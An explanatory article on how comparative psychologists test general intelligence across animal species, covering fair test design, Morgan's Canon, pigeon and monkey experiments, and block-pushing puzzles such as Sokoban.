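# Testing general intelligence in animals: puzzle batteries, fair comparison between species, and what the results show

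## What general intelligence in an animal could mean

Comparative psychology is the study of how animals, including humans, perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. One of its oldest questions is whether an animal can have general intelligence, a broad ability that it uses on many kinds of problems, or only a collection of separate skills. To find out, researchers give the same subjects a test battery, which is a set of different tasks such as mazes, puzzle boxes and memory tests, and compare results across the tasks.

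The argument over what such tests reveal goes back to two sets of experiments. In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden puzzle boxes. Their escape times fell gradually over repeated trials, and he attributed their success to trial and error. In the 1910s, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees stack crates and join sticks to reach fruit. They sometimes succeeded suddenly after a run of failures, and he credited them with insight.

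### Three meanings of the term

The oldest technical meaning comes from tests on people. Early in the twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical factor, g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a long review of the animal evidence, reports that g typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in people's scores. The review also uses g for the same pattern among individuals of one animal species, and G for its counterpart across species. To look for G, researchers average each species' scores on each task and check whether the species that do well on one task also do well on the rest.

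When most people call an animal intelligent, they mean that this particular animal copes with a wide range of problems, which is not quite the same as either of these. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g cannot measure that, because it describes differences within a population. It is therefore undefined for a single raven, however many problems the raven solves.

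An invented example shows the separation. Three animals from each of three species attempt two tasks, each scored out of ten. Each pair in the table gives one animal's maze score, then its puzzle-box score, and a score of 7 or more counts as solving the task.

| What holds | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| g only | (1, 5) (2, 6) (3, 7); average (2, 6) | (3, 3) (4, 4) (5, 5); average (4, 4) | (5, 1) (6, 2) (7, 3); average (6, 2) |
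| G only | (0, 2) (1, 1) (2, 0); average (1, 1) | (2, 4) (3, 3) (4, 2); average (3, 3) | (4, 6) (5, 5) (6, 4); average (5, 5) |
| Broad individual success only | (7, 10) (8, 9) (9, 8); average (8, 9) | (8, 10) (9, 9) (10, 8); average (9, 9) | (8, 9) (9, 8) (10, 7); average (9, 8) |

In the top row, the better maze-runners of each species are also its better box-openers, so g is present. But the species with the best maze average has the worst box average, which rules out G, and no animal solves both tasks. The middle row turns this round. Within each species the good maze-runners are poor at the box, yet species C beats B and B beats A on both tasks. In the bottom row every animal solves everything, and the small differences that remain show no positive correlation at either level. (Two tasks are far too few to count as a wide range, and real scores never line up this neatly.)

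Mismatches between g and G also occur in real data, and Burkart and colleagues discuss how they might arise. Researchers could find g without G if only a few of the species they compare have g, or if the species are so close in general ability that special aptitudes obscure the difference. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for instance, are keener than bonobos and gorillas to extract food from objects, which helps them on some tasks but not others. G without g is more surprising, but it could arise if species have accumulated separate skills in a nested way, so that a species with five skills has the same four as another species plus one more. Averages would then rise together across tasks even though no animal had a general ability. Burkart and colleagues think it more likely that studies within a species usually have so few subjects that they can easily miss g when it exists.

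An average score does not show whether an individual succeeds broadly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues invent two subjects who each get 15 of 24 items right, spread over six tasks. The first gets some items right on every task, while the second fails two tasks outright, so the first looks like the generalist. Sorting the same items by difficulty and subject matter shows that the first subject fails every item of one kind, while the second is reliable on easy items and does worse only as the items get harder. The second profile is closer to what the researchers mean by generality, which is consistent success up to the difficulty that a subject can handle.

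### One broad ability or many narrow ones

A disagreement about how minds work underlies the statistics. On a domain-specific account, an animal's mind consists of specialised mechanisms, often called modules, that each evolved to deal with one recurring problem and are no use for others. On a domain-general account, some processes, such as working memory or learning from consequences, help with all kinds of problems.

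Evolutionary theory gives a reason to start from the domain-specific account. When a problem recurs over many generations, natural selection can favour a built-in solution that is quick and reliable. General processes have to learn their solutions, often slowly, and may need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, so they should be advantageous mainly where the environment is unpredictable. Burkart and colleagues therefore take a mind made up entirely of specialised mechanisms as the null model, the default that evidence for general intelligence has to overturn. As evidence for specialisation in people, *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, cites children who develop early in only one domain and brain damage that destroys one ability but spares others.

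The two accounts are compatible, since a general ability can use the modules' output. They are hard to tell apart by watching a skilled animal, because a skill that began as slow, effortful learning can become automatic with practice. Burkart and colleagues note that chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without tools do not. Speed and ease are therefore poor evidence that a skill is inborn. Variation between individuals and groups of the same species is a better clue that the skill was learned.

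One impressive performance is weak evidence of general intelligence. Birds that store food can have an outstanding memory for where they put it and be unremarkable at everything else. Digging wasps go through an elaborate routine of measuring the hole where they will place a larva and its prey. The routine looks thoughtful, but when something interrupts the wasps, they start again from the beginning.

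A battery makes that kind of specialisation easier to detect, because a mechanism for finding buried seeds should not help with opening a box or judging which of two piles is larger. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on eleven tasks, including tests of memory, self-restraint and telling quantities apart. But *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, raises the worry that even varied tasks might all draw on the same mechanism, such as associative learning, in which an animal learns which cues or actions lead to reward without needing to represent why. Scores would then correlate, and researchers could mistake one widely useful process for a general intellect. This is a bigger problem for a claim that animals have a general ability to reason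 than for a claim that some general process affects their scores, since associative learning is itself fairly general.

### From performance to ability

A test records what an animal did on a particular day with a particular apparatus. Researchers infer the animal's ability from that record, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

An animal can solve a problem by understanding it or by repeating an action that once worked by chance. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the British founder of modern comparative psychology, had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and the habit had grown from there, though someone who saw only the finished trick might suppose that the dog understood latches. The same explanation fits Thorndike's cats. Under his law of effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods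 in Comparative Cognition* explains it, good consequences strengthen a behaviour and bad ones weaken it, so a cat that first opened its box by chance will come to open it quickly without understanding the mechanism. Even matching results in two species may have different causes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that associative learning contributes more to the battery scores of other animals, while people are more likely to work out rules.

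Failure is just as ambiguous. An animal may do badly because it is frightened, poorly motivated or short-sighted. Researchers call such influences contextual variables, and they need to measure them because an easy-going animal with sharp eyes could do better on every task in a battery for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Burkart and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave 43 mice a cognitive battery and took 21 other measurements, from swimming speed and balance to reactions to stress. The mice's general learning factor was unrelated to direct measures of fear or to physical fitness, but it correlated with a tendency to explore. When researchers gave mice a drug that reduces anxiety, the animals explored more but did no better on the tasks. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry that bold animals only look clever, at least in mice.

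When an animal solves a problem, researchers can test an explanation of its success by working out what else the animal would do if that explanation were true. A dog that understood its latch should be able to open one that slides sideways, whereas a dog with a habit of lifting should keep lifting. Psychologists call this a transfer test, which is a new version of a solved problem where the learned cue no longer helps but the underlying principle still does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and others that researchers should study an animal's errors, limits and biases as closely as its successes, since two mechanisms that produce the same correct answers will often produce different errors.

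The same caution applies to the results of a whole battery. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs' scores but treats it as only a statistical construct until it has passed further tests, such as whether it correlates with traits that theory links to intelligence.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Anthropomorphism is explaining an animal's behaviour by human-like mental processes without sufficient evidence. People readily see such processes even in geometric shapes. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes in 1944, nearly all of them described the shapes in human terms, as fighting or chasing one another. Crows may have been dropping nuts from a height long before there were cars, so dropping nuts on roads doesn't show that they have worked out that cars will crack them. That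 explanation is a guess without an experiment that varies the traffic.

Anthropocentric bias is a different mistake. *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (Scotto, 2024) defines it as treating characteristically human ways of experiencing and thinking as the "gold standard" for understanding other animals. Someone can have this bias without crediting the crow with any human thoughts. They might mark it down for solving a problem differently from a person, or never think to test it on anything that people do not do well. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people often overrate their own reasoning and then hold animals to that inflated standard.

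Guarding against anthropomorphism can contribute to anthropocentric bias. A researcher who fears false positives will demand stronger evidence before concluding that an animal can, say, plan. With the same data, this stricter standard will produce more false negatives, where the researcher denies that an animal can plan when it can. Only better experiments reduce both kinds of error at once. The stricter standard becomes anthropocentric if the researcher accepts weaker evidence for planning in people.

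In *How to Study Animal Minds*, Andrews reports that three textbooks warn students against both anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism. Andrews would keep the first warning and drop the special rule against anthropomorphism, partly because ordinary scientific standards already forbid unjustified claims. The other reason is that everyday ideas about minds help researchers form hypotheses. One chimpanzee may cover its fearful grin with a hand, while another goes only for food a dominant rival cannot see. These movements are quite different, and researchers would hardly think to study them together without the everyday idea of knowing what someone else can see. I find this persuasive, but the hypotheses still have to be tested.

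### Morgan's Canon

Morgan's Canon, a rule Morgan published in 1894, is the best-known safeguard against anthropomorphism. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one can account for it. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes Morgan's later qualification that the rule does not exclude a higher explanation if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

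In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes a strong version of the canon, on which researchers should accept the lower explanation whenever both it and the higher one fit the data, from a weaker version on which they should only refrain from accepting the higher one. Fitzpatrick's objection to the strong version is hard to answer. When the data don't discriminate between two explanations, researchers should stay neutral, and a standing preference for the lower one makes them more likely to underrate animals.

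Defenders of the canon usually reply that lower explanations are simpler, and the main objection is that "simpler" has no single meaning here. Halina (2026), in *Morgan’s Canon*, lists several possible meanings: the fewest cognitive processes, the fewest evolutionary changes, or a ranking that puts associative learning below abilities such as imagination. These can favour opposing explanations of the same animal's behaviour. If people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, counting evolutionary changes favours one sophisticated mechanism inherited from a common ancestor, whereas ranking by sophistication favours a less sophisticated mechanism for the chimpanzee. An associative explanation may also need many assumptions about what the animal has met before, which makes it less simple. Morgan himself did not base the canon on simplicity, and wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation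 is no necessary criterion of its truth".

Morgan's argument for his canon was evolutionary. According to Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, it assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions hold, behaviour that the lower faculty already produces is weak evidence for the higher one, because producing the same behaviour would bring no new advantage. Clatterbuck and Sober reject the common view that this argument is fatally flawed, though they do not set out to defend the canon itself. A more recent defence is that associative learning is known to be widespread and is therefore the safer explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a circularity in this defence. If researchers attribute every ambiguous case to association,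 association will look more widespread than the evidence warrants.

*The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey in which over 70% of researchers still agreed at least somewhat that the canon is important for interpreting experiments, although many of those who commented said it was ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Halina suggests a narrower use that is easier to justify. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out association before crediting the species with an understanding of causes, because association is then a plausible explanation.

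## How tests favour human-like subjects, and how to correct them

Morgan's Canon applies when researchers explain what an animal has done, but anthropocentric bias can affect a result earlier, when they choose the task. A task that seems natural to a person may not suit an animal with different eyes, limbs or fears. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, name three things every subject needs for a fair comparison: senses that can easily pick out the apparatus and objects, the motor skills to handle them, and enough motivation to take part and pay attention. Giving every species a physically identical task doesn't guarantee any of these.

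### Senses and bodies

Common marmosets are small South American monkeys. Most males cannot tell red from green, while most females can. In a memory test with red and green cups, the females would have an advantage that looked like better memory. Researchers therefore test marmosets with yellow and blue objects, or black and white ones. In tasks that involve handling things, they also have to allow for marmosets having claws where other monkeys have nails.

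Gibbons did poorly in early experiments that required them to pull in food tied to the far end of a string, because researchers laid the strings flat on the ground. Gibbons have long, hook-like hands that suit swinging from branches, and they struggle to pick up anything thin from a flat surface. In 1967 the primatologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, and the gibbons he tested solved the problem.

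An animal's hands can affect its results even on tests of other abilities. *The lemur baseline*, a study that tested lemurs on a standard set of tasks called the Primate Cognition Test Battery, discusses a social-learning task with a human demonstrator, in which the animal had to shake a transparent tube or push a stick into it to get a reward. Lemurs, baboons and long-tailed macaques all failed. Yet wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones, which suggests that they do learn from one another. The study suggests that the task might be more informative if the demonstrator belonged to the animal's own species and the problem suited its hands.

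Elephants had a reputation for failing tests of sudden problem-solving. For *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington, two adult females and a seven-year-old male named Kandula. They first put fruit out of reach beyond the bars and supplied bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves with the sticks, hit the walls and pried at the doors, but never used one to reach for the fruit.

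The researchers then hung fruit from a cable in the yard, too high to reach with a trunk, and left out sticks and something to stand on. The females had an aluminium tub, and Kandula had a plastic cube, about 60 cm high, that he already knew as a toy. Again, none of them used a stick. But in his seventh session, Kandula rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and pulled down the branch. The next day he did it again about two minutes after the researchers hung the food out of reach. He later fetched the cube from a passageway where they had hidden it, and when they took it away he used a tractor tyre instead.

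Foerder and colleagues think the stick was the obstacle because an elephant uses its trunk to smell and feel as well as to grip. When the trunk grips a stick, its tip curls backwards and may close, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel the food it is trying to reach. Standing on a cube brings the tip closer to the food and leaves it free to smell and feel.

This correction changed the result for only one of the three elephants. The researchers ran 28 sessions with the females, who reached for the food but never moved the tub, although they had some training in pushing large objects. Kandula had learned to stand on a tub for health checks, and in his first session he had rolled the cube and briefly stood on it, away from the food. It is therefore debatable how sudden his solution was. But if the researchers had offered only sticks, they would have recorded all three elephants as failing.

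### Fear, boredom and appetite

Motivation is harder to check than eyesight. Schubiger and colleagues collected studies of how temperament relates to test scores, and the results are mixed. Long-tailed macaques that stayed upset for longer after a loud noise did worse at reversal learning, in which the animal has to adjust after the researcher swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on tasks about the physical world, but not on social ones. Emotionally reactive male marmosets took part less in a hidden-object test but scored as well as the others. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that emotion and motivation affect scores mainly through attention, and that they are a minor source of error if researchers control for them.

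Species can differ in temperament without differing in ability. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared easy-going macaque species with strictly hierarchical ones. They differed in temperament but did similarly well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see or know.

Researchers can check an animal's attention by giving it an easy version of the task before and after the hard one. In a memory test with marmosets, they ran a session with no delay, then sessions with six different delays, then another with no delay. The marmosets beat chance in both no-delay sessions but did worse in the second. Some of their errors in the sessions with delays may therefore have come from flagging interest. Without the no-delay sessions, researchers would have counted those errors as forgetting.

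Using food as the test item can interfere with an animal's performance. Baboons and long-tailed macaques were better at choosing the larger of two quantities when shown inedible tokens instead of food. Some studies found that brown capuchins, a South American monkey, did better with food. Using tokens for every species would therefore help the baboons and macaques but might handicap the capuchins.

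### Upbringing, earlier tests and missing animals

The apes and children in comparative studies also differ in upbringing. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, criticise two decades of studies that found people superior to apes in social intelligence. These studies compared Western Europeans with captive apes that had grown up cut off from European styles of social interaction. Because the two groups differed in rearing, test preparation and often test conditions as well as species, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to species. Leavens and colleagues point out that early intelligence testers made the same mistakes when they ranked groups of people.

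To separate the effects of species and upbringing, researchers can compare animals of the same species that were raised differently. Chimpanzee infants from an enriched nursery did better than infants from a standard one on tasks of joint attention, in which the infant and another individual attend to the same thing. But researchers found no difference between mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees on 13 of 16 tasks from the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Because upbringing can affect some scores and not others, researchers have to check its effect on each task.

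Previous testing is a similar worry, because institutions have few long-lived animals and test the same ones repeatedly. Rosenberger, Simmler and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Performance of goats in a detour and a problem-solving test* by assigning 108 goats to three groups of 36. In 44 sessions over four to five months, the first group took tests in which they chose between objects for food. The second group spent a similar time alone in the arena and received as many rewards from the experimenter, but took no tests. The third group spent the same time there but received no rewards from the experimenter. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of taking tests, and comparing the last two isolates that of friendly contact with a person.

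All three groups then faced two new problems. In one, they had to walk round a fence through a gap, which the researchers moved to the other side after four trials. In the other, they had to open a food container with an unfamiliar lid. Neither months of testing nor friendly contact notably changed either result. Practice can help, since pheasants that had already dealt with transparent obstacles did better on a new detour task, but these findings suggest that the benefit is small when the new task is of a different kind.

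Place and breed made a much larger difference. At a Swiss site, the groups of dairy goats opened the container in an average of 3.2 to 3.9 trials out of five. At a German site, every group averaged below 0.9, although the experimenters were the same and the set-up was almost identical. The dairy goats at the two sites were of different breeds, which may explain part of the gap. But the dwarf goats came mainly from one population, and they too touched the lid more often in Switzerland, though none opened it at either site. A researcher comparing goats with another species would have reached quite different conclusions at the two sites.

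Only 67 of the 108 goats contributed to the container results. Eight had been too stressed during training for the earlier tests, 29 would not reliably eat from the container when it was open, and four had missing trials because of human or technical errors. Researchers have to exclude some animals, since a goat that won't approach a container can't show whether it could open one. But if they exclude many more nervous animals from one species than from another, they end up comparing the boldest animals of the first with typical animals of the second.

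Researchers can correct for the bias from dropouts by reporting which animals dropped out and repeating the analysis with the reluctant ones included. Including them does not always change the results much. In marmosets and squirrel monkeys, leaving out the individuals that needed more testing time improved participation but did not change performance on tests of memory and self-restraint.

### Marking the human answer as correct

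Researchers may match the senses, apparatus and upbringing across species and still bias the result by treating the human response as the right one. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, discuss the many studies in which a person hides food and points to it, and the animal passes if it follows the gesture. Apes mostly fail unless they have had intense experience with people, whereas domesticated animals tend to do better. Bräuer and colleagues find the apes' failure unsurprising because apes compete for food and have little reason to expect anyone to tell them where it is, and because wild apes rarely inform one another about outside events.

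If that explanation is right, chimpanzees should choose better when the experimenter's cues are competitive instead of cooperative, and Schubiger and colleagues report that they do. The chimpanzees' original failure was therefore at least partly due to not expecting help, and it would have been wrong to conclude that they were generally unable to read human movements.

Bräuer and colleagues want researchers to replace this anthropocentric approach with a biocentric one, which starts from the problems a species faces in its own environment and uses the senses it relies on there. They also want more tests of skills at which other animals outperform people. Animals have already outperformed people on some laboratory tasks, using methods that people don't usually use.

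#### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with no prize behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining one. Staying wins only if the first guess was right, which happens a third of the time, so switching wins two thirds of the time. A player who switches on a fraction *s* of trials wins (1 + *s*)/3 of them on average. Most people stay. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the possible reasons and found some at every stage of the problem, each enough to mislead people on its own.

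*Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (Herbranson and Schroeder, 2010) describes a version of the Monty Hall problem for pigeons. Three keys lit up white and the bird pecked one. After a second of darkness, that key and one other lit up green while the third stayed dark, and a peck on the winning key brought grain. The birds had up to 100 trials a day. Students played the same game for points on a touch screen, over 200 trials. In a reversed version, the computer placed the prize after the first choice so that staying won two thirds of the time. Another version for pigeons made staying and switching equally good. Each group had six subjects.

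| Version | Best choice | Pigeons switching, first day to last | Students switching, first 50 trials to last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Switch | 36% to 96% (30 days) | 57% to 66% |
| Reversed | Stay | 30% to 4% (15 days) | 30% to 28% |
| No advantage | Neither | 33% to 24% (30 days) | Not tested |

By the end of the standard version, the pigeons were winning 64% of trials, close to the maximum of 67%. A player who switches as often as the students did by the end can expect to win about 55%. The reversed version shows that the pigeons had learned which response won more often and would have learned the opposite just as well, so they need not have understood the odds. When neither response won more often, the birds developed no common preference.

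Later experiments undermine the idea that pigeons are better at this problem than people. In the original comparison, the pigeons had far more practice than the students. In *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children* (2012), Mazur and Kahlbaugh gave all three groups many trials, and the students began to switch on most trials much sooner than the pigeons did. Some individuals in every group came to switch almost every time, but most did not. When the researchers raised the chance of winning by switching to 90%, every student and all but one pigeon learned to switch nearly every time.

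Instructions seem to matter too. In *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018) told 100 students only how to move a cursor and what the sounds for right and wrong answers meant. Over up to 500 trials with either three or eight doors, the students learned to switch doors at high rates, slightly earlier and more often than 24 capuchins and seven rhesus macaques. When the students then read the standard problem on paper, only about one in five chose to switch, much the same as students who had done an unrelated computer task instead.

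People can evidently learn the best response from experience and still get the problem wrong when they reason about it in words. Pigeons and students perform quite similarly when a researcher scores their choices over many trials, but pigeons can't take a test that requires a reasoned answer to a single case. Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different abilities, so the second shouldn't be the standard for the first.

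#### Monkeys and the shortcut

Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, studied what happens when a better solution appears after a subject has learned a good one. They trained students, capuchins and rhesus macaques to move a cursor to a striped square, then a dotted square, then a blue triangle that appeared only after the first two steps. In the test, 96 trials worked the same way. In another 96, mixed in with these, the triangle was visible from the start and the subject could go straight to it. The old sequence still worked but took longer.

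Fourteen of the 20 capuchins that completed the training took the shortcut the first time it was available, as did five of the seven rhesus macaques. Only one of the 56 students did. Every monkey had used it by its eighth opportunity. Among the students who ever used it, the median first use was at the 43rd opportunity, and only 22 of the 56 used it on more than 5% of the trials that allowed it.

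The ranking depends on what counts as correct. On trials where only the taught sequence was available, the students were more accurate than the capuchins. If the researchers had treated that sequence as the right answer on every trial, they would have ranked people first and marked the monkeys' faster solution as a mistake.

The students had less to gain from the shortcut, though, so their results don't necessarily show that they were inflexible. They already got 97% of all trials right, and they made more errors on an ordinary trial if they had just used the shortcut. The monkeys showed no such increase in errors, and the shortcut made them more accurate as well as faster. The students had also needed a median of 56 training trials, against 1,008 for the rhesus macaques and 2,316 for the capuchins. Watzek and colleagues suggest that people put the rule into words, which fixes it more firmly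 in their minds.

Watzek and colleagues first hypothesised that monkeys take the shortcut to spare a limited working memory. In an earlier version of the task, subjects had to remember where the squares had flashed up, and baboons took the shortcut on 99% of trials. Pope, Fagot and colleagues, in *Optional-switch cognitive flexibility in primates*, found that chimpanzees took it less often than baboons but more often than people. Watzek and colleagues left the squares on the screen, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and expected them to follow the rule more often. The monkeys kept taking the shortcut, so working memory cannot be the main explanation.

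Obedience does not fully explain the students' behaviour. In related studies with the earlier version, half the students kept to the rule after the researchers had encouraged them to try something new, and about 30% did so even after watching a video of the shortcut. Culture has some influence. Among the Himba, a seminomadic people of Namibia, 60–70% failed to adopt the shortcut, a smaller share than among Western students. Other monkeys may be less flexible than capuchins. Russell, Buckley and colleagues had monkeys remove rods from an apparatus to release a reward, then rearranged the rods so that fewer were in the way. The capuchins adapted much as apes do, but only one of five squirrel monkeys became efficient.

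### Varying the conditions systematically

Most of the corrections so far depend on someone guessing what is wrong with a particular test. The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a more general procedure in the 1960s. Suppose rats do better than goldfish at reversal learning. The fish may just be less hungry, and a researcher cannot make a fish and a rat equally hungry, because a day without food affects them differently. Bitterman's solution was to test the fish at many levels of hunger, from mild to severe. If the fish perform like the rats at one of those levels, the original difference probably came from hunger. If they never do, hunger is a poor explanation, and the researcher moves on to the size of the reward, the time between trials or the brightness of the signals.

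This is slow because testing five levels of each of four variables in every combination would take 625 groups of animals. In practice, researchers vary one or two variables at a time and may miss a combination that works. They also have to think of the right variable. Someone who varied only the length and thickness of the elephants' sticks would have kept recording failures.

The British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed an extreme form of this idea. As Zentall (2021) summarises it in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, all vertebrates probably have comparable intellectual abilities, after correcting for differences in senses, movement and incentives. Zentall tested several consequences of this hypothesis with pigeons, which in each case either showed the ability in question or had biases similar to those of people. The hypothesis encourages researchers to keep looking for conditions in which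 an animal succeeds. However, it is very hard to refute, because a defender can always attribute failures to a variable that nobody has tested. Systematically varying the conditions can make that explanation less and less plausible, but cannot rule it out completely.

### Comparing errors and limits

Even a well-adjusted test doesn't show how an animal solved a problem if researchers record only whether it succeeded. A pigeon and a student who both switch doors in the Monty Hall problem, for instance, may have used quite different processes. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). Taylor's proposed solution, signature testing, is to study errors, biases and limits.

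The researchers first identify the processes that could plausibly produce success. For each one, they predict where it should fail or which mistakes it should cause. They then choose conditions in which those predictions differ and compare the resulting patterns across species.

*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* describes a test that distinguishes two ways of generalizing without scoring either as correct. A pigeon might learn to go left when it sees red alone or blue alone, and right when it sees red and blue together. It also learns to go left for green alone and for yellow alone, but never sees those two together during training. The test then presents green and yellow together, and nothing in the training determines which response is correct. A pigeon that generalizes by resemblance should go left, because the pair looks like its parts. A pigeon that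 has learned the rule that a pair means the opposite of its parts should go right. Rats and pigeons generalized by resemblance, while people tended to follow the rule.

The method also works alongside ordinary scoring. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes comparisons of pigeons with monkeys on a number task and a task that involved recognising strings of letters. The researchers checked whether the pigeons succeeded on a transfer test, as the monkeys had, and then whether finer details of their behaviour matched. With numbers, one such detail is whether subjects confuse seven and eight more often than two and eight, as they would if they represented quantities approximately.

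Signature testing requires theories precise enough to predict particular errors, and many abilities have no such theory. Different processes can also produce the same pattern of errors, just as they can produce the same correct answers. Boredom makes an animal err more often, and short sight changes which errors it makes, so researchers still need to check senses and motivation before they interpret the pattern.

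### Whether adapted tests remain comparable

One objection to adapting tests to each species is that it makes comparison impossible. If a monkey chooses between coloured cups and a dog between scented ones, the dog may score higher because its cups were easier to tell apart. Keeping the task identical avoids that problem but again favours species whose senses suit the task.

ManyManys, a collaboration of laboratories that test very different kinds of animals, has had to work out how to compare species fairly. *Challenges and Promises of Big Team Comparative Cognition*, by Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues, describes a two-stage approach. Researchers first test every species under conditions as close to identical as possible, to get a baseline. They then test the same ability with tasks adapted to each species' senses, needs and preferences. Even the pause between trials may have to change,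 since 15 minutes might be reasonable for a fish in its aquarium but unsuitable for a monkey in a testing box.

Researchers tested primates and cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, on a choice between two portions of food. They removed one portion if the animal went to the other first, much as a visiting fish swims off if the cleaner keeps it waiting. To get both, the animal had to start with the portion that would be removed. Adult wrasse outperformed capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans. Laurent Prétôt and others later put the task on a computer, which removed the human experimenter, and made it more relevant to how primates live. The capuchins then did as well as the fish had done in the original version. The original difference in performance was real, but it was not evidence that capuchins could not solve the problem.

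The two-stage design only partly answers the objection. If a species does badly in both stages, the case for a real difference in ability is stronger, though a further adaptation might still change the result. If it does badly only in the first, the adaptation may have removed an unfair obstacle, or it may have made the problem easier. To tell which, researchers need to know which features define the ability and must stay fixed. In a memory test, the delay must stay fixed but the colour of the cups can change, though even a fixed delay of 30 seconds may not be equally demanding for a bee and an elephant. Close relatives need less adaptation of the apparatus, so comparing them is safer in this respect, but Schubiger and colleagues warn that relatedness does less to equalise motivation and attention.

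Alessandroni and colleagues also want researchers to record each species' strategies and errors. They say that researchers competing to publish studies of clever animals sometimes adjust a definition until their favoured species meets it, which counters the bias towards people. A large team of specialists in different animals can make this harder by agreeing on common terms and clear criteria for interpreting the animals' behaviour.

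## Block-pushing puzzles such as Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in Japan in 1981. The player walks around a small warehouse, seen from above, and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The rules are simple and luck plays no part. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve long before the player notices, so the game is an attractive way to test whether a subject looks ahead.

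Psychologists have used Sokoban to test problem solving in people. *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving*, for example, reports separate planning and execution scores for each player and compares them with results from tests of working memory and reasoning. But no non-human animal appears to have played Sokoban in a published study. In the most similar experiments, pigeons pushed a box under a banana or away from a key, and ants carried an awkward load through narrow doorways.

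### Rules and deadlocks

The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square further, as long as the square beyond it is empty. The player can never pull a box, so to move one left, the player has to stand on its right, which is possible only if there is floor there.

Many pushes are irreversible because the player can push boxes but not pull them. If a box is in the middle of an open room, the player can walk round it and push it back. Once it touches an outer wall, the player can slide it along the wall but can't get behind it to push it away. A box in a corner can't be moved at all. If the box can no longer reach a target, the level is in deadlock, meaning that no sequence of legal moves can solve it. Boxes can also trap each other, as when two sit side by side against a wall, and a badly placed box can stop the player from reaching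 the place where the next push has to start.

The game continues after a deadlock, and a player may make dozens more moves before realising that the level is lost. A researcher who records only successes and failures would miss the most informative move, the push that made the level unsolvable.

If the player could pull boxes as well as push them, the player could undo any sequence of moves, so no position would be a dead end. *Push-Pull Block Puzzles are Hard* (2017) examines puzzles of this kind. An animal that moved the boxes at random would eventually solve any such level that had a solution, so success alone would be very weak evidence of planning, and researchers would have to count the moves.

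### Why a hard game can have easy levels

Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. The Sokoban problem belongs to this class, and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it, so in that sense none of them is harder.

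The computer scientist Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete by showing how to build a position that simulates a computer with limited memory. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* strengthens the result with a construction that needs no walls, only clusters of boxes that work like logic gates. In one cluster, pushing a certain box the wrong way leaves it permanently stuck. *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (2025) proves that Push-1, a simpler puzzle where the player only has to reach a particular place, is also PSPACE-complete. So are some puzzles where the player can pull boxes as well as push them, which shows that irreversible pushes are not the only source of difficulty.

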